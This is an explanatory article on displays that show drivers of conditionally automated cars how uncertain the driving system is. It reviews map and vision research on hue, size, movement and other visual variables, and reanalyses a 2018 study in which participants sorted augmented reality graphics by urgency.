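# Showing drivers an automated car's uncertainty: the effects of hue, size, movement and direction

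## What an uncertainty display is and what it is for

An uncertainty display is a graphic or light inside a car that drives itself part of the time. It shows the driver, before anything goes wrong, how likely the driving system is to cope with the current situation. Designers have tried faces, rows of bars, strips of light and coloured markings that appear to lie on the road. Researchers study which displays people read correctly and whether a correct reading changes what people do.

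Fog may gather while a car is driving itself along a motorway and its driver is watching a film on the centre screen. As the fog thickens, the cameras detect lane markings at shorter and shorter distances, until the system can no longer hold its lane with enough margin and signals the driver to take over. A driver who has not looked up learns about the fog only then. An uncertainty display would have shown the system's growing difficulty in the minutes before.

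Engineers call this arrangement conditional automation. It is Level 3 of the six levels (0 to 5) in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the classification most of the field uses. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, explains that at Level 3 the person has no duty to watch the road or supervise the car but must always be available to resume driving. The signal to resume driving is called a takeover request.

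Level 3 is the only level at which a driver may stop watching and still be called back at short notice. For that reason Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, singles it out as the hardest level for the driver. At Level 4 the car must bring itself to safety without help, while at Level 2 the driver has to watch throughout, however capable the car is. For example, in November 2026 Mercedes-Benz won German approval for a system that changes lanes, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights, but it is still a Level 2 system and the driver remains responsible (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). Nobody could buy a Level 3 car when Kunze wrote, so the early studies relied on simulators and mock-ups.

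The UN (2023) regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, sets the timing of takeover requests on motorway-type roads at speeds up to 130 km/h. Bad weather counts as an unplanned event, so the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. Any film playing on the car's own screen must stop at the same moment. Within four seconds the signal must escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to stop itself. Unless something has failed badly, it must first wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 250 metres.

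The same regulation requires a light that shows the system is active. This light stays constant in regular operation and changes when the takeover request starts, for instance by flashing or turning another colour. Because it has only these two states, it does not change as fog thickens unless the system requests a takeover.

A graded signal would fill that gap. After a takeover request, a driver absorbed in a film has only a few seconds to look at the road, work out what is happening and act. Kunze argues that if a bar had been rising beforehand, the driver could have looked up earlier and assessed the traffic, or taken the wheel before the request. The bar needs to change gradually, since one that jumps from bottom to top is just another alarm. Kunze suggests that the car could also use messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment about breakdowns or roadworks, so that the bar starts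 to rise before the car's own sensors detect the obstacle.

No uncertainty display can give gradual warning of a sudden event such as a load falling from a truck, which the UN includes with bad weather in its list of unplanned events. A driver who keeps checking the display on a clear road also takes back some of the monitoring that Level 3 was meant to remove.

### What the display is about

Automation uncertainty is how likely the driving system is to fail or reach a limit in the present situation. Confidence is the same measure on a reversed scale. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition. Kunze adds that this uncertainty belongs to the system and exists whether or not anyone is looking. The value shown to the driver has to come from the car's own estimates of how well its sensors and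 software are working, and no graphic can be more accurate than that value.

Perceived uncertainty is how uncertain a viewer thinks the car is, judging by the display alone. It can be higher or lower than the car's actual uncertainty. Urgency is how soon the viewer feels they must attend or act. A flashing red bar can feel very urgent to someone who has no idea that it concerns the car's confidence. The distinction matters because several experiments asked people about urgency, and we can only assume that their results also apply to uncertainty.

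A single level of uncertainty also doesn't show where the uncertainty arises. Fog, for example, causes uncertainty about what the sensors detect. Kunze, following the human-factors researchers Endsley and Jones, calls this data uncertainty and distinguishes it from uncertainty in interpreting the data and in predicting what will happen next.

A car can be unsure which manoeuvre is right even in perfect visibility. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, describes a Level 3 car in congested traffic that meets emergency crews directing all vehicles off at an exit because of a crash ahead. Even if its cameras detect the crews clearly, the car has to hand control to the driver because it can't follow their directions.

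A display might instead show the chance that the driver will soon be needed, which doesn't always rise and fall with either kind of doubt. If the route leaves the motorway in two kilometres and the system works only on motorways, the driver will certainly be needed, even though nothing about the situation is in doubt. Conversely, a car in light mist may lose some of its view, slow down and never need the driver. Gerber and colleagues based their display on this chance, so a high level meant that a takeover request was likely if the situation got any worse. That seems most useful for a driver who is watching a film and wants to know whether to stop. A driver who has already looked up might get more from knowing what the car cannot see.

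Kunze also distinguishes the uncertainty of the whole system from that of a single function. For example, faded lane markings make steering unreliable but don't affect the function that keeps a distance from the car in front. A single bar for the whole system would rise without showing which function had the problem. A separate bar for each function would show this, but would give the driver more to read.

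### Why lower trust can be a success

An uncertainty display is usually meant to calibrate trust, which means matching a person's trust in the system to what the system can do. Kunze takes this idea from a 2004 review by Lee and See. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the car's abilities, leads to misuse. Kunze mentions a photograph of a driver asleep in a moving Tesla whose system required constant supervision. When people trust the system less than its abilities warrant, which is called distrust, they typically switch it off even though it would have handled the situation.

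Suppose a driver rates their trust in an automated car at 9 out of 10 throughout a journey, half of it in sunshine and half in fog. The car deserves a 9 in sunshine but perhaps only a 4 in fog. Suppose that with an uncertainty display, the driver instead gives it a 9 in sunshine and a 5 in fog. Average trust drops from 9 to 7, which a questionnaire at the end of the drive might record as a loss, but the error in fog shrinks from five points to one. The driver's trust now changes with the car's ability, which Lee and See call resolution.

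Kunze therefore expects an uncertainty display to lower trust. Gerber and colleagues recount that, among the first displays tested in simulators, a face that signalled uncertainty raised trust, while a row of bars lowered it. The designers of the bars argued that this made trust better calibrated. Their argument is sound in principle, but a fall in trust doesn't prove it. A display that lowered every rating in the example to 5 would also reduce trust, and would leave the driver wrongly suspicious on a clear road. To test whether calibration has improved, an experimenter has to ask about trust several times, at different levels of uncertainty, and check whether it falls as the car becomes less certain.

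### Where the graphic goes and what can change in it

The early displays sat in the instrument cluster, the panel behind the steering wheel that holds the speedometer. Drivers know to look there. The main objection to this placement in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2017) is that drivers must glance at the panel regularly, which disturbs whatever else they are doing, and may miss a change between glances.

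A peripheral display is meant to remove the need for glances, because people can notice it without looking at it directly. One example is a strip of light at the edge of view that changes in brightness or colour while the driver watches a film. The display should be easy to ignore for most of the journey.

A head-up display projects an image into the driver's view of the road, so the driver can read it while looking towards the road. The image can also cover something important on the road, or hold the driver's attention so firmly that they miss the traffic behind it, and Kunze lists both as known hazards. An augmented reality display is a head-up display whose graphics line up with real objects or lanes. It could put a coloured marking around the one vehicle that the system is having trouble tracking, which suits the uncertainty of single functions better than a bar in the corner does. The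 categories overlap, as when Gerber and colleagues put their bars beside a film in a head-up display, where a viewer might look at them directly or see them in peripheral vision.

Wherever the graphic appears, it conveys information through visual variables, which are properties a designer can change for that purpose. The ones that matter most for animated displays are easy to picture on a plain vertical bar.

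| Visual variable | What changes | Example on a bar |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Whether the colour is red, yellow, green or blue | A green bar turns yellow, then red |
| Saturation | How vivid or greyish the colour is | A vivid red bar fades to a greyish red, no lighter or darker than before |
| Lightness | How light or dark the colour is | A pale blue bar darkens to navy |
| Size | Length, width or area | The bar grows from two centimetres to six |
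| Movement | Whether the graphic changes place, and how fast | The bar starts to sway from side to side |
| Pulse frequency | How often the graphic brightens and dims | One pulse every two seconds becomes two pulses every second |
| Direction | Which way the movement goes | Stripes that ran down the bar now run up it |

The idea comes from maps, and Kunze traces it to Jacques Bertin, who in 1967 named position, size, shape, lightness, orientation, hue and texture as the basic means of showing information graphically. Morrison added saturation and the arrangement of a symbol's parts in 1974. In 1992 MacEachren added three more specifically for showing uncertainty: how crisp a symbol's edges are, how transparent it is and how coarse its pixels are. All of these can be printed, but movement, pulse frequency and direction need a screen or a lamp, so mapmaking offers less guidance on them.

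Real displays seldom change one variable at a time. The bars that Gerber and colleagues built vary in hue, size, movement and direction together. This is a reasonable way to make a signal hard to miss, but if viewers read it correctly, nobody can tell which of the four variables helped or whether one of them made the signal harder to read. Even a plain green-to-red scale usually changes in lightness as well as hue, because the yellow in the middle is lighter than the red at the end.

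Direction can mean two things in an uncertainty display. One is the way a graphic moves, such as up, down, outwards or towards the driver. The other is the direction of the scale, or whether more of something means more certainty or less. Dashboards already use both kinds of scale: a fuel gauge falls as trouble approaches, while a temperature gauge rises. Uncertainty displays also differ in this way. Gerber and colleagues point out that the early row of bars showed the system's ability, so more bars meant more certainty, whereas a heartbeat display of Kunze's beat faster as uncertainty rose. Upward-moving stripes could be used with either kind of scale. A finding that people associate upward motion with growing uncertainty would therefore not show whether they read a tall bar as certainty or uncertainty.

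### Four questions to ask of any display

People may confuse the levels of an uncertainty display. If a bar has four pulse rates, most viewers will tell the slowest from the fastest, but some will confuse the two in the middle. Telling levels apart is easier in experiments that show them side by side than in a car, where the driver sees one level at a time and has to compare it with a memory.

People should be able to put the levels of an uncertainty display in the intended order. Blue, orange, purple and green bars are easy to tell apart, but there is no reason for two people to rank them alike. The natural test is to give people the shuffled levels without a key and ask them to sort them. Kunze ran such a sorting task for augmented reality graphics. Agreement among participants is not enough, because they may all choose the reverse of the order the designer meant.

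People may sort the levels of a display perfectly without reading them as uncertainty. A bar might look like speed, battery charge or the distance to the next car. If an experimenter explains beforehand that the bars show uncertainty, the study tests how well they suit that meaning once it is known, but doesn't test whether a driver would have guessed it. Some studies instead collected ratings of urgency, which is a separate measure.

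Drivers may understand an uncertainty display without acting on it. For example, a driver who fully understands a rising bar may keep watching a film because it is good. A green bar may also encourage longer looks away from the road, which is dangerous only if the car's estimate is wrong. Testing how drivers respond requires a simulator or a real car, and measures of behaviour instead of opinion. Kunze used eye tracking to see how often drivers checked the road and the display, and recorded how long they took to resume driving after a takeover request and how close in time they came to a collision.

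## What map research and vision science predict

Mapmakers had to show uncertainty long before car designers did. A flood map may rest on a careful survey in one valley and rough estimates in the next, and a reader deciding where to build needs to know which areas were only estimated. Much of the early work on what people read as uncertain therefore used maps. Vision scientists measured what people notice quickly and what they miss, which matters more for a driver watching a film than for someone studying a map.

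### From printed marks to moving ones

*Semiology of Graphics* (Bertin, 1983, the English translation of the 1967 book) starts from the fact that a sheet of paper has only two dimensions. A chart of one company's share price over time uses both, so to add a second company, the designer has to vary the marks themselves, for example by drawing one line thicker. Bertin called such differences in size, lightness or colour "retinal" variations. Mapmakers need them from the start because geography already takes up both dimensions.

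Viewers can rank differences in some visual properties without a key, but not in others. Roth (2015) explains in *Visual Variables* that a dark dot on white paper looks like more of something than a pale dot does, while a green dot only looks different from a purple one. For this reason, Bertin classed position, size, lightness and texture as ordered, but not hue. In 1995 MacEachren argued that saturation, crispness, transparency and coarseness of pixels also have a strong order. By this theory, hue is a poor way to show levels of anything, so a green-to-red scale of uncertainty should fail.

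Bertin was also sceptical of moving maps. Köbben and Yaman (1995), in *Evaluating dynamic visual variables*, recount his objection that motion would dominate size, colour and the other variables, and so spoil the map's message. Once computers made animation practical, Dibiase, MacEachren and colleagues (1992), in *Animation and the role of map design in scientific visualization*, added three dynamic variables to the static ones. Duration is how long a scene stays on the screen, rate of change is how much differs from one scene to the next, and order is the sequence in which the scenes appear. By 1994 the list had grown to six, with the addition of the moment at which something changes, the frequency with which it recurs, and the synchronisation of two changes. A pulsing bar uses frequency, and a bar that sways faster uses rate of change. The six variables don't include the direction of a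 movement, so they don't help in deciding whether stripes should move up or down.

Köbben and Yaman showed twelve such animations to ten cartographers. The cartographers could clearly read rate of change as more or less, but only for a small number of levels. Frequency worked fairly well, though most of them struggled at first to see what it meant. Long durations bored them. Ten specialists are far too few for firm conclusions, and Köbben and Yaman offered the test only as a first attempt.

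### Which marks people read as uncertain

In *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012) tested the static variables on 72 people who studied or worked with geographic information. Each trial showed three symbols in a column, labelled "uncertain" at the top and "certain" at the bottom. Participants rated how logical each set was, from 1 (illogical) to 7 (logical).

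Of the 76 sets, 22 showed uncertainty in general, using symbols that differed in only one visual variable. They covered eleven variables, each in both directions. For example, people rated one set with the blurred disc at the uncertain end and another with the sharp disc at that end. The other 54 sets showed particular kinds of uncertainty, such as the precision of a date.

Crispness, position and lightness averaged above 5, and the most common rating for crispness and position was 7. Arrangement, size and transparency averaged between 4 and 5, while saturation, hue, orientation and shape averaged below 4. The low rating for saturation was surprising because mapmakers had long recommended it. *Cartographic guidelines on the visualization of attribute accuracy*, for instance, repeats the advice to draw certain information in pure colours and uncertain information in grey.

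The poor rating for hue is weaker evidence against hue than it seems, because *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) tested olive, green and purple, and few people have ever learned an order for those. *Color and Uncertainty* (Tak and Toet, 2014) used the same seven-point rating with 21 people and 62 sets of three hues. The sets with red for uncertain, orange or yellow in the middle and green for certain scored highest, and four participants mentioned traffic lights when they explained their choices. Yellow suggested certainty beside orange and red, but uncertainty beside green and blue.

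Bertin was right that hue has no inherent order, but people have learned to order a few sets of hues. The 2012 rating is therefore evidence against using olive, green and purple, but not against using green, yellow and red.

Participants in both experiments were told what the symbols were about and saw all three levels together, so the ratings don't show whether a driver would guess the meaning or recognise a level seen alone.

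MacEachren and colleagues then tested whether people could use the better symbols. Thirty participants saw a key and then two map regions, each with nine symbols, and had to click on the region that was less certain overall. Participants were as fast and accurate with blurred discs as with discs of different lightness. They took longer to compare pictures, such as a smiley or an hourglass, than plain geometric symbols (3.8 seconds on average against 3.1), and were no more accurate overall. This slightly favours showing a bar rather than a face to a driver who can spare only a glance.

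### Signs that move

*Animation as a Visual Indicator of Positional Uncertainty in Geographic Information* (Keßler and Lotstein, 2018) compared static and moving symbols in an online test with 163 volunteers. Dots on a map showed a car's satellite positions along a drive through New York. Each dot had an uncertainty from 1 to 7, indicating how far the car might have been from that spot. On each of eleven pages, participants had to circle either the most or the least uncertain dot, without a key to the symbols.

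On three pages the dots were still, and the more uncertain ones were larger, more transparent or both. On the other eight pages the dots moved in one of two ways. Either a dot moved slowly away from its measured position and snapped back, as if on a rubber band, or it moved between random points on an invisible circle. More uncertain dots moved further, and some of these pages also varied the dots' size or transparency.

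A questionnaire at the end asked what each property had meant:

| Property | More of it means more uncertain | More of it means less uncertain | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 148 | 3 | 12 |
| Transparency | 129 | 16 | 18 |
| Size | 112 | 32 | 19 |

Movement clearly did best. Most people took a larger dot as more uncertain, whereas participants in 2012 had accepted size only when smaller meant more uncertain. The reversal is probably because a larger circle on a map can look like a larger area in which the car might have been. Some participants may also have learned to link larger dots with uncertainty from the pages where the largest dots moved furthest. Whatever the reason, designers can't count on size having a fixed meaning.

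People needed time to understand the movement. The median response time was 23.1 seconds on the first animated page, compared with an average of 12.5 seconds on the other pages. After that first page, people answered slightly faster than they had with the static dots, and they were most consistent on pages that combined movement with another variable. But everyone saw the pages in the same order, with the static ones first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

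Participants still disliked the animations. About two thirds picked a static version as the best for the task, and at least three quarters named an animated one as the worst. Combinations were very hard to interpret for 42% of participants, even though their answers on those pages were among the most consistent.

The result for movement probably overstates how well it would work as a signal in cars. On this map, movement showed uncertainty almost literally, because the dot wandered over the area where the true position could be. A bar in the instrument cluster doesn't represent a location, so its swaying could mean many things. The nearest equivalent in a car would be an augmented reality marking that wobbles around a lane edge the cameras can't locate exactly.

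### What people notice and what they miss

A single red dot among a hundred green ones is easy to spot, and adding more green dots hardly slows the search. Vision scientists call features that stand out this way preattentive, because people detect them before directing attention to any one object. In *Visualizing Data with Motion* (2005), Huber and Healey write that this detection often takes 200 milliseconds or less. Kunze and colleagues list size, orientation, hue, density, lightness and motion among these features. They add that combining several features hinders detection unless all of them carry the same information.

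In these experiments, one object differs from others on the screen at the same moment, whereas a lone bar in a car differs only from how it looked earlier. The speed at which people find a red dot among green ones therefore does not guarantee that a driver will notice a green bar turning red.

People are much better at spotting a difference in flicker rate when lights with the same rate blink in step. Huber and Healey showed eight people a grid of 400 yellow squares and asked whether a block of nine was flickering at a different rate from the rest. When squares with the same rate blinked in step, people were wrong less than 1% of the time. When they blinked out of step, errors rose to 46.5%, which is close to guessing. The lamps in a strip around a windscreen should therefore pulse in step.

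Cybulski and Krassanakis (2023), in *Motion velocity as a preattentive feature in cartographic symbolization*, set a harder task, giving 103 students one second to spot the fastest-changing of twenty symbols on a map. Rotating symbols were the easiest to find, followed by symbols that pulsed in size and then blinking ones. Students also did best when the five speeds were spaced on an exponential scale. This later study therefore supports speed as a quick signal only for some kinds of motion and some spacings.

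A peripheral display has to be noticeable when the viewer is looking elsewhere. Kunze and colleagues note that people see detailed colour and shape only in a small part of the visual field at any moment. A large patch of colour remains visible well to the side, but a small shift from yellow to orange is easy to miss there. Huber and Healey describe an experiment by Bartram and colleagues in which people worked on a demanding task while symbols elsewhere on the screen changed. Participants noticed a still symbol starting to move more easily than one changing colour or shape, both near the centre of gaze and far from it.

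Noticing a pulse is easier than judging its rate. Near the centre of gaze, people can tell two flicker rates apart when they differ by 2 to 5%. Far from the centre, fast flicker rates have to differ by 100% or more, according to the earlier research that Huber and Healey review. A driver watching a film might therefore notice a light pulsing at the edge of view but be unable to tell whether it is at the second or third level.

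People can also miss changes in plain view, even large ones, which is called change blindness. A sudden change normally creates a flash of motion that draws the eye. If the change happens during a blink or a glance elsewhere, the viewer misses that flash and can detect the change only by remembering what was there before. A very slow change creates no flash. This is a problem for uncertainty displays, which are supposed to rise gradually. For example, a bar that shifts from green to orange over two minutes as fog thickens may never catch the driver's eye.

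Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris in 1999, people counted the passes in a film of a ball game, and about half of them missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players. A driver absorbed in a film might miss a change in the uncertainty display in the same way. Moving the display closer to the film wouldn't necessarily help, since the gorilla crossed the middle of the scene people were watching.

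### Fading or calling for attention

These findings predict that a good display would use movement to get the driver's attention and colour to show how uncertain the car is. Movement or pulsing should be better at making a driver look up from a film, because it works away from the centre of gaze and continues for as long as the car is uncertain, so a driver who misses its start can still notice it ten seconds later. Once the driver is looking, a familiar sequence of hues should show the level of uncertainty better than the speed of the movement does, at least for people who can tell those hues apart. With either hue or speed, a few widely spaced levels should work better than many fine ones. Size should need a further cue, such as a marked scale, to show whether large or small means high uncertainty.

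Movement can also distract people. In Bartram's experiments, flicker was the least distracting, followed by back-and-forth movement, then spreading motion, and travel over long distances was the most distracting. Drivers may well dislike any of these, as the volunteers in New York's virtual streets did.

The main reason to doubt that the map results apply to cars is that maps and cars show uncertainty for nearly opposite purposes. A mapmaker usually wants readers to rely on the solid data, so uncertain items should fade into the background. In a car, the driver needs to pay attention when the system is uncertain. Kunze and colleagues make this point, and the 2012 ratings support it when compared with Roth's account of which symbols stand out on a map.

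| Visual variable | Version that MacEachren and colleagues found people accept as less certain | Version that stands out, according to Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Crispness | Fuzzier | Crisper |
| Position | Further from the centre | Nearer the centre |
| Lightness | Lighter | Darker, on a light background |
| Size | Smaller | Larger |
| Transparency | More obscured | More opaque |
| Arrangement | More irregular | More irregular |

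For five of the six variables, people accepted the less noticeable version as uncertain. Only irregular arrangement both suggests uncertainty and attracts the eye. A car display that copied the map results would therefore become harder to see as the car got into difficulty.

People seem to read a graphic differently depending on their task. Tak and Toet describe a 2009 experiment by Bisantz and colleagues in which participants ranked colours. Participants assigned the colours that contrasted most with the background to high uncertainty when they were looking for uncertainty, but to high certainty when they were judging certainty. This suggests that drivers would read a conspicuous graphic as a sign of trouble, and the drivers tested by Kunze and colleagues put several variables in the reverse of the map order.

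The two purposes conflict most for blur and transparency. Both resemble uncertainty, since a person who can't see something clearly is uncertain about it. A blurred lane marking in a head-up display would fairly represent what the cameras detect in fog, but it would be pale and hard to see against the foggy road just when the driver needs it. Reversing the scale, so that the marking becomes sharp and solid as the car loses track of the lane, would make it visible, but drivers would have to read a clear marking as a sign of doubt. Size and lightness are easier to reverse because a large or dark bar doesn't resemble clear sight.

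## A sorting experiment with eleven visual variables

Research on maps doesn't establish whether drivers order the levels of a graphic as map readers do or in reverse. Kunze and colleagues tested this directly in a 2018 augmented reality study that designers of uncertainty displays still rely on. Forty-six people sorted eleven kinds of graphic by urgency and then rated how well each suited its purpose. Hue did best in both tasks. However, uncertainty was never mentioned in the sorting task, and later researchers have credited the study with findings it doesn't contain.

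### Barriers beside the lane and bars ahead

Kunze and colleagues wanted to show the car's uncertainty about steering separately from its uncertainty about braking and accelerating, and to place each on the part of the road it concerned. For steering, they considered colouring the road surface or drawing virtual crash barriers along the lane. For braking and accelerating, they considered a virtual obstacle or a series of bars on the road ahead, like those that cars already use to show the distance adaptive cruise control keeps from the vehicle in front. They chose the barriers and the bars because the two would not overlap. Kunze explains in the thesis that an obstacle would have overlapped the barriers in a bend.

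The researchers took nine variables from the mapmakers' list: position, size, lightness, orientation, hue, grain (how coarse or fine a pattern is), saturation, crispness and transparency. They added movement and pulse frequency. They left out shape, arrangement and pixel coarseness, which either have no natural order or didn't suit the layout.

Each variable had three levels, which made 66 versions across the two overlays, all set in the same road scene. The hue levels were blue, purple and red. For position, the barriers shifted to make the lane look wider or narrower, and the bars changed height above the road. Movement animated those shifts at three speeds, and frequency used three flashing rates. Some changes, such as a different line pattern, showed up well on a long barrier but not on a bar, so for orientation and grain the researchers altered the bars themselves. Ten people in a pilot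 study confirmed that the three levels of every variable could be told apart.

Twenty-three participants saw only the steering overlay, and the other 23 saw only the braking overlay. They were 18 to 54 years old, with an average age of 30, and all had a driving licence. Five had used adaptive cruise control or a lane-keeping assistant. All participants worked at a 27-inch monitor in a soundproof laboratory, and a video explained each task beforehand.

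In the first session, participants saw the three levels of each of the eleven variables in random order, one variable at a time, and dragged them into order of urgency. In the second session, they saw each set of levels again, in the order they had chosen, and used a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) to rate their agreement with a statement about the set's suitability for "steering the vehicle" or for "braking and accelerating".

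### How the sorting score works

Kunze and colleagues used a single number to measure how consistently people sorted each variable. A variable's three levels form three pairs, and each pair sorted in the expected order earns one third of a point. If the expected order is blue, purple, red, the six possible orderings score as follows.

| Order chosen, least urgent first | Pairs in the expected order | Score |
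|---|---|---|
| Blue, purple, red | 3 | 1 |
| Purple, blue, red | 2 | 0.67 |
| Blue, red, purple | 2 | 0.67 |
| Purple, red, blue | 1 | 0.33 |
| Red, blue, purple | 1 | 0.33 |
| Red, purple, blue | 0 | 0 |

These six scores average 0.5, which is the score expected by chance. The researchers scored every answer twice, once against the order that earlier research suggested and once against its reverse, and the two scores always add up to 1. They averaged each set of scores over the group and reported the higher average and its order. The reported figure therefore can't fall below 0.5, and it would average about 0.55 if 23 people sorted at random.

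An average score near the middle can mean that people had no idea how to sort a variable, or that they sorted it confidently but in opposite directions. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, helps to distinguish these cases. It would be about 0.32 if people answered at random, and about 0.5 if half of them sorted the variable in one order and half in the reverse order.

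The spread matters because variables with the same average can have different patterns of error. For steering, hue and saturation both averaged 0.9565, but hue had a standard deviation of 0.1148 and saturation one of 0.2085. Across 23 people, that average is a total of 22 points out of 23 for each variable. Each person could score only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so only one combination of scores fits each pair of figures. Three people each lost a third of a point on hue by misplacing one pair, while one person lost a full point on saturation by reversing the whole order and the other 22 made no mistakes.

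A driver who confuses purple with red misjudges the level by one step, but one who reverses the scale will relax as the car gets into difficulty and worry when all is well.

### Where people agreed

The table gives the results for six of the variables, with standard deviations in brackets. Preference is the average slider rating, which Kunze and colleagues report as a number only for the four variables that people liked best.

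| Variable | Sorting score, steering | Sorting score, braking | Preference, steering | Preference, braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.957 (0.115) | 0.986 (0.070) | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| Saturation | 0.957 (0.209) | 0.928 (0.245) | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| Frequency | 0.899 (0.274) | 0.899 (0.234) | 65.8 | 59.2 |
| Transparency | 0.913 (0.288) | 0.870 (0.344) | 68.2 | 59.0 |
| Size | 0.754 (0.417) | 0.913 (0.251) | Not stated | Not stated |
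| Movement | 0.913 (0.251) | 0.710 (0.338) | Not stated | Not stated |

The arithmetic that separated hue from saturation can also convert the other variables' scores into numbers of people. The next table adds the two groups together, and "majority order" means the order with the higher average. For frequency and movement, more than one combination fits the published figures.

| Variable | Fully in the majority order | Partly out of order | Fully reversed |
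|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 42 | 4 | 0 |
| Saturation | 43 | 1 | 2 |
| Frequency | 38 or 39 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Transparency | 41 | 0 | 5 |
| Size | 36 | 4 | 6 |
| Movement | 30 to 33 | 12 | 1 to 4 |

Hue's lead in sorting is small. One more person sorted saturation perfectly than hue, and 41 people sorted lightness perfectly, the same number as for transparency. Hue differs from the others in that none of the 46 participants reversed it. Kunze and colleagues did not test whether sorting scores differed significantly between variables, and gaps of one or two people are too small to justify ranking the top five.

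Movement caused a different kind of error. People rarely reversed the whole order, so they broadly agreed that faster meant more urgent, but twelve put at least one pair in the wrong order. Ten of the twelve were in the braking group, where the bars moved up and down. The barriers, which moved sideways, were much easier to sort. People seem to have had trouble telling the speeds apart, even though the pilot participants had managed it and all three animations were on the screen together. A driver who sees only one speed at a time would probably find it harder still.

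Transparency produced the opposite pattern. Nobody made a partial mistake, so people could tell the three levels apart, but five ordered them backwards. Better spacing between the levels would not have helped these five, though explaining the scale might have.

Almost everyone saw an order in the grain of the bars, but they split almost evenly over which end was urgent. In the braking group, the average was 0.52, close to what guessing would produce, but the standard deviation was 0.49. These figures fit only if eleven people chose one order, ten chose exactly the reverse and two fell in between. A designer who tested grain on a few colleagues might easily get the same answer from all of them and conclude that the order was obvious.

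Position and crispness, the two variables that map readers had rated most logical, were among the worst here. Position scored 0.57 for steering, barely above what random sorting would give, and 0.83 for braking. Crispness scored 0.77 for steering and 0.59 for braking. The result for position probably reflects the drawings more than position in general, because a wider or narrower lane and a higher or lower bar are quite different graphics. On the maps, position meant how far a symbol sat from the centre. A designer therefore can't assume that every version of "position" or "movement" will work because the variable appears on a list of good ones.

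### What people preferred

The preference ratings set hue apart from the other variables far more clearly than the sorting results did. Hue's average rating was about 15 points above the next variable's for steering and about 20 points above for braking. In pairwise comparisons, the braking group rated hue significantly higher than all ten other variables, and the steering group rated it significantly higher than all but saturation.

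Kunze and colleagues suggest that hue may stand out more, or that people may like it because they are used to seeing colour signal urgency. In support of the second explanation, they found that participants who sorted a variable faster also tended to rate it higher. According to the thesis, faster sorting also went with more consistent sorting. These links are consistent with a preference for familiar scales but don't establish that familiarity was the cause, since a graphic that stands out would also be quick to sort.

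The ratings are a poor guide to whether drivers would understand a display, because each participant rated the levels in their own order. Two people who disagreed about which end of a scale was urgent could both give it 90. Transparency, for instance, had the second-highest rating for steering, although two of the 23 people in that group had reversed it. A real car would have to use one order for everyone, and those two would then see a display they had never rated.

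People also found some variables easy to sort but didn't much like them. Orientation scored 0.81 for steering and 0.88 for braking, better overall than size or movement, but the preference chart appears to rank it second from last, with movement fifth and size seventh.

### The variables that ran backwards

Size, lightness, saturation and crispness came out in the reverse of their order on maps. Kunze and colleagues report the reversal but don't state which end of each scale people took as urgent. Readers can infer that end from the map order, which comes from ratings that MacEachren and colleagues collected for size, lightness and crispness, and from mapmakers' usual advice for saturation.

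| Variable | Less certain on a map | More urgent in the driving scene |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Smaller | Larger |
| Lightness | Lighter | Darker |
| Saturation | Greyer | More vivid |
| Crispness | Fuzzier | Sharper |

In each case, the urgent end is easier to see. Kunze and colleagues attribute this to the different purposes of maps and cars, an explanation that fits the pattern.

People agreed on the new direction much more for some variables than for others. For size, 20 of the 23 people who saw the bars took larger to mean more urgent, and only one fully reversed the order. Among those who saw the barriers, 16 did so and five chose the exact reverse. For crispness, the braking group split almost evenly, perhaps because blur suggests doubt.

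Transparency kept its map direction, but it may still fit the pattern. MacEachren and colleagues describe the uncertain end of that scale as "more obscured", which could mean that the symbol itself is faint or that a solid symbol hides whatever lies beneath it. They mention that transparency is visible only if the symbol covers something, which favours the second meaning. If that is what they meant, map readers had already accepted the more solid symbol as less certain, and drivers judged a solid overlay more urgent than a faint one. Transparency would then be the one variable that needed no reversal to make uncertainty conspicuous.

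### Urgency in place of uncertainty

The participants sorted by urgency because people in pilot studies had struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. Kunze and colleagues chose urgency because it is a more familiar word and also implies a higher chance that the driver will have to take over. This was a sensible way to get a usable answer from every participant, but it meant that the experiment measured judgments of urgency rather than of uncertainty.

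A planned motorway exit can be urgent without any uncertainty, so even if people sort a graphic well by urgency, they may not read it as a sign of the car's uncertainty.

The change of word also weakens the comparison with maps. MacEachren and colleagues asked which end of a scale looked uncertain, whereas Kunze and colleagues asked which end looked urgent. The results for size, lightness, saturation and crispness may have reversed because of the driving scene, the question or both. Large, dark, vivid and sharp things might look more urgent on a map as well. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could show the same road scenes to two groups, asking one about urgency and the other about how unsure the car is. If the second group chose blurred and pale graphics, a designer would have to decide whether the display should express doubt or warn the driver. The results for hue would probably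 differ less between the groups than those for crispness, since red suggests trouble under either question.

The substitution is easy to overlook when summarising the study. The abstract of the 2018 paper correctly describes the variables as ordered by urgency, but the abstract of Kunze's thesis describes them as ordered from low to high uncertainty.

The pilot participants' difficulty is a finding about uncertainty displays, though the researchers treat it only as a reason to change the wording. The participants had trouble with the idea the display was meant to convey even though they were sitting at a computer with nothing else to do. A driver in traffic may well turn "the car is 60% sure" into "do I need to do something?" without noticing. A display that people read as showing urgency might be good enough for that driver, if the need to act rises with the car's uncertainty.

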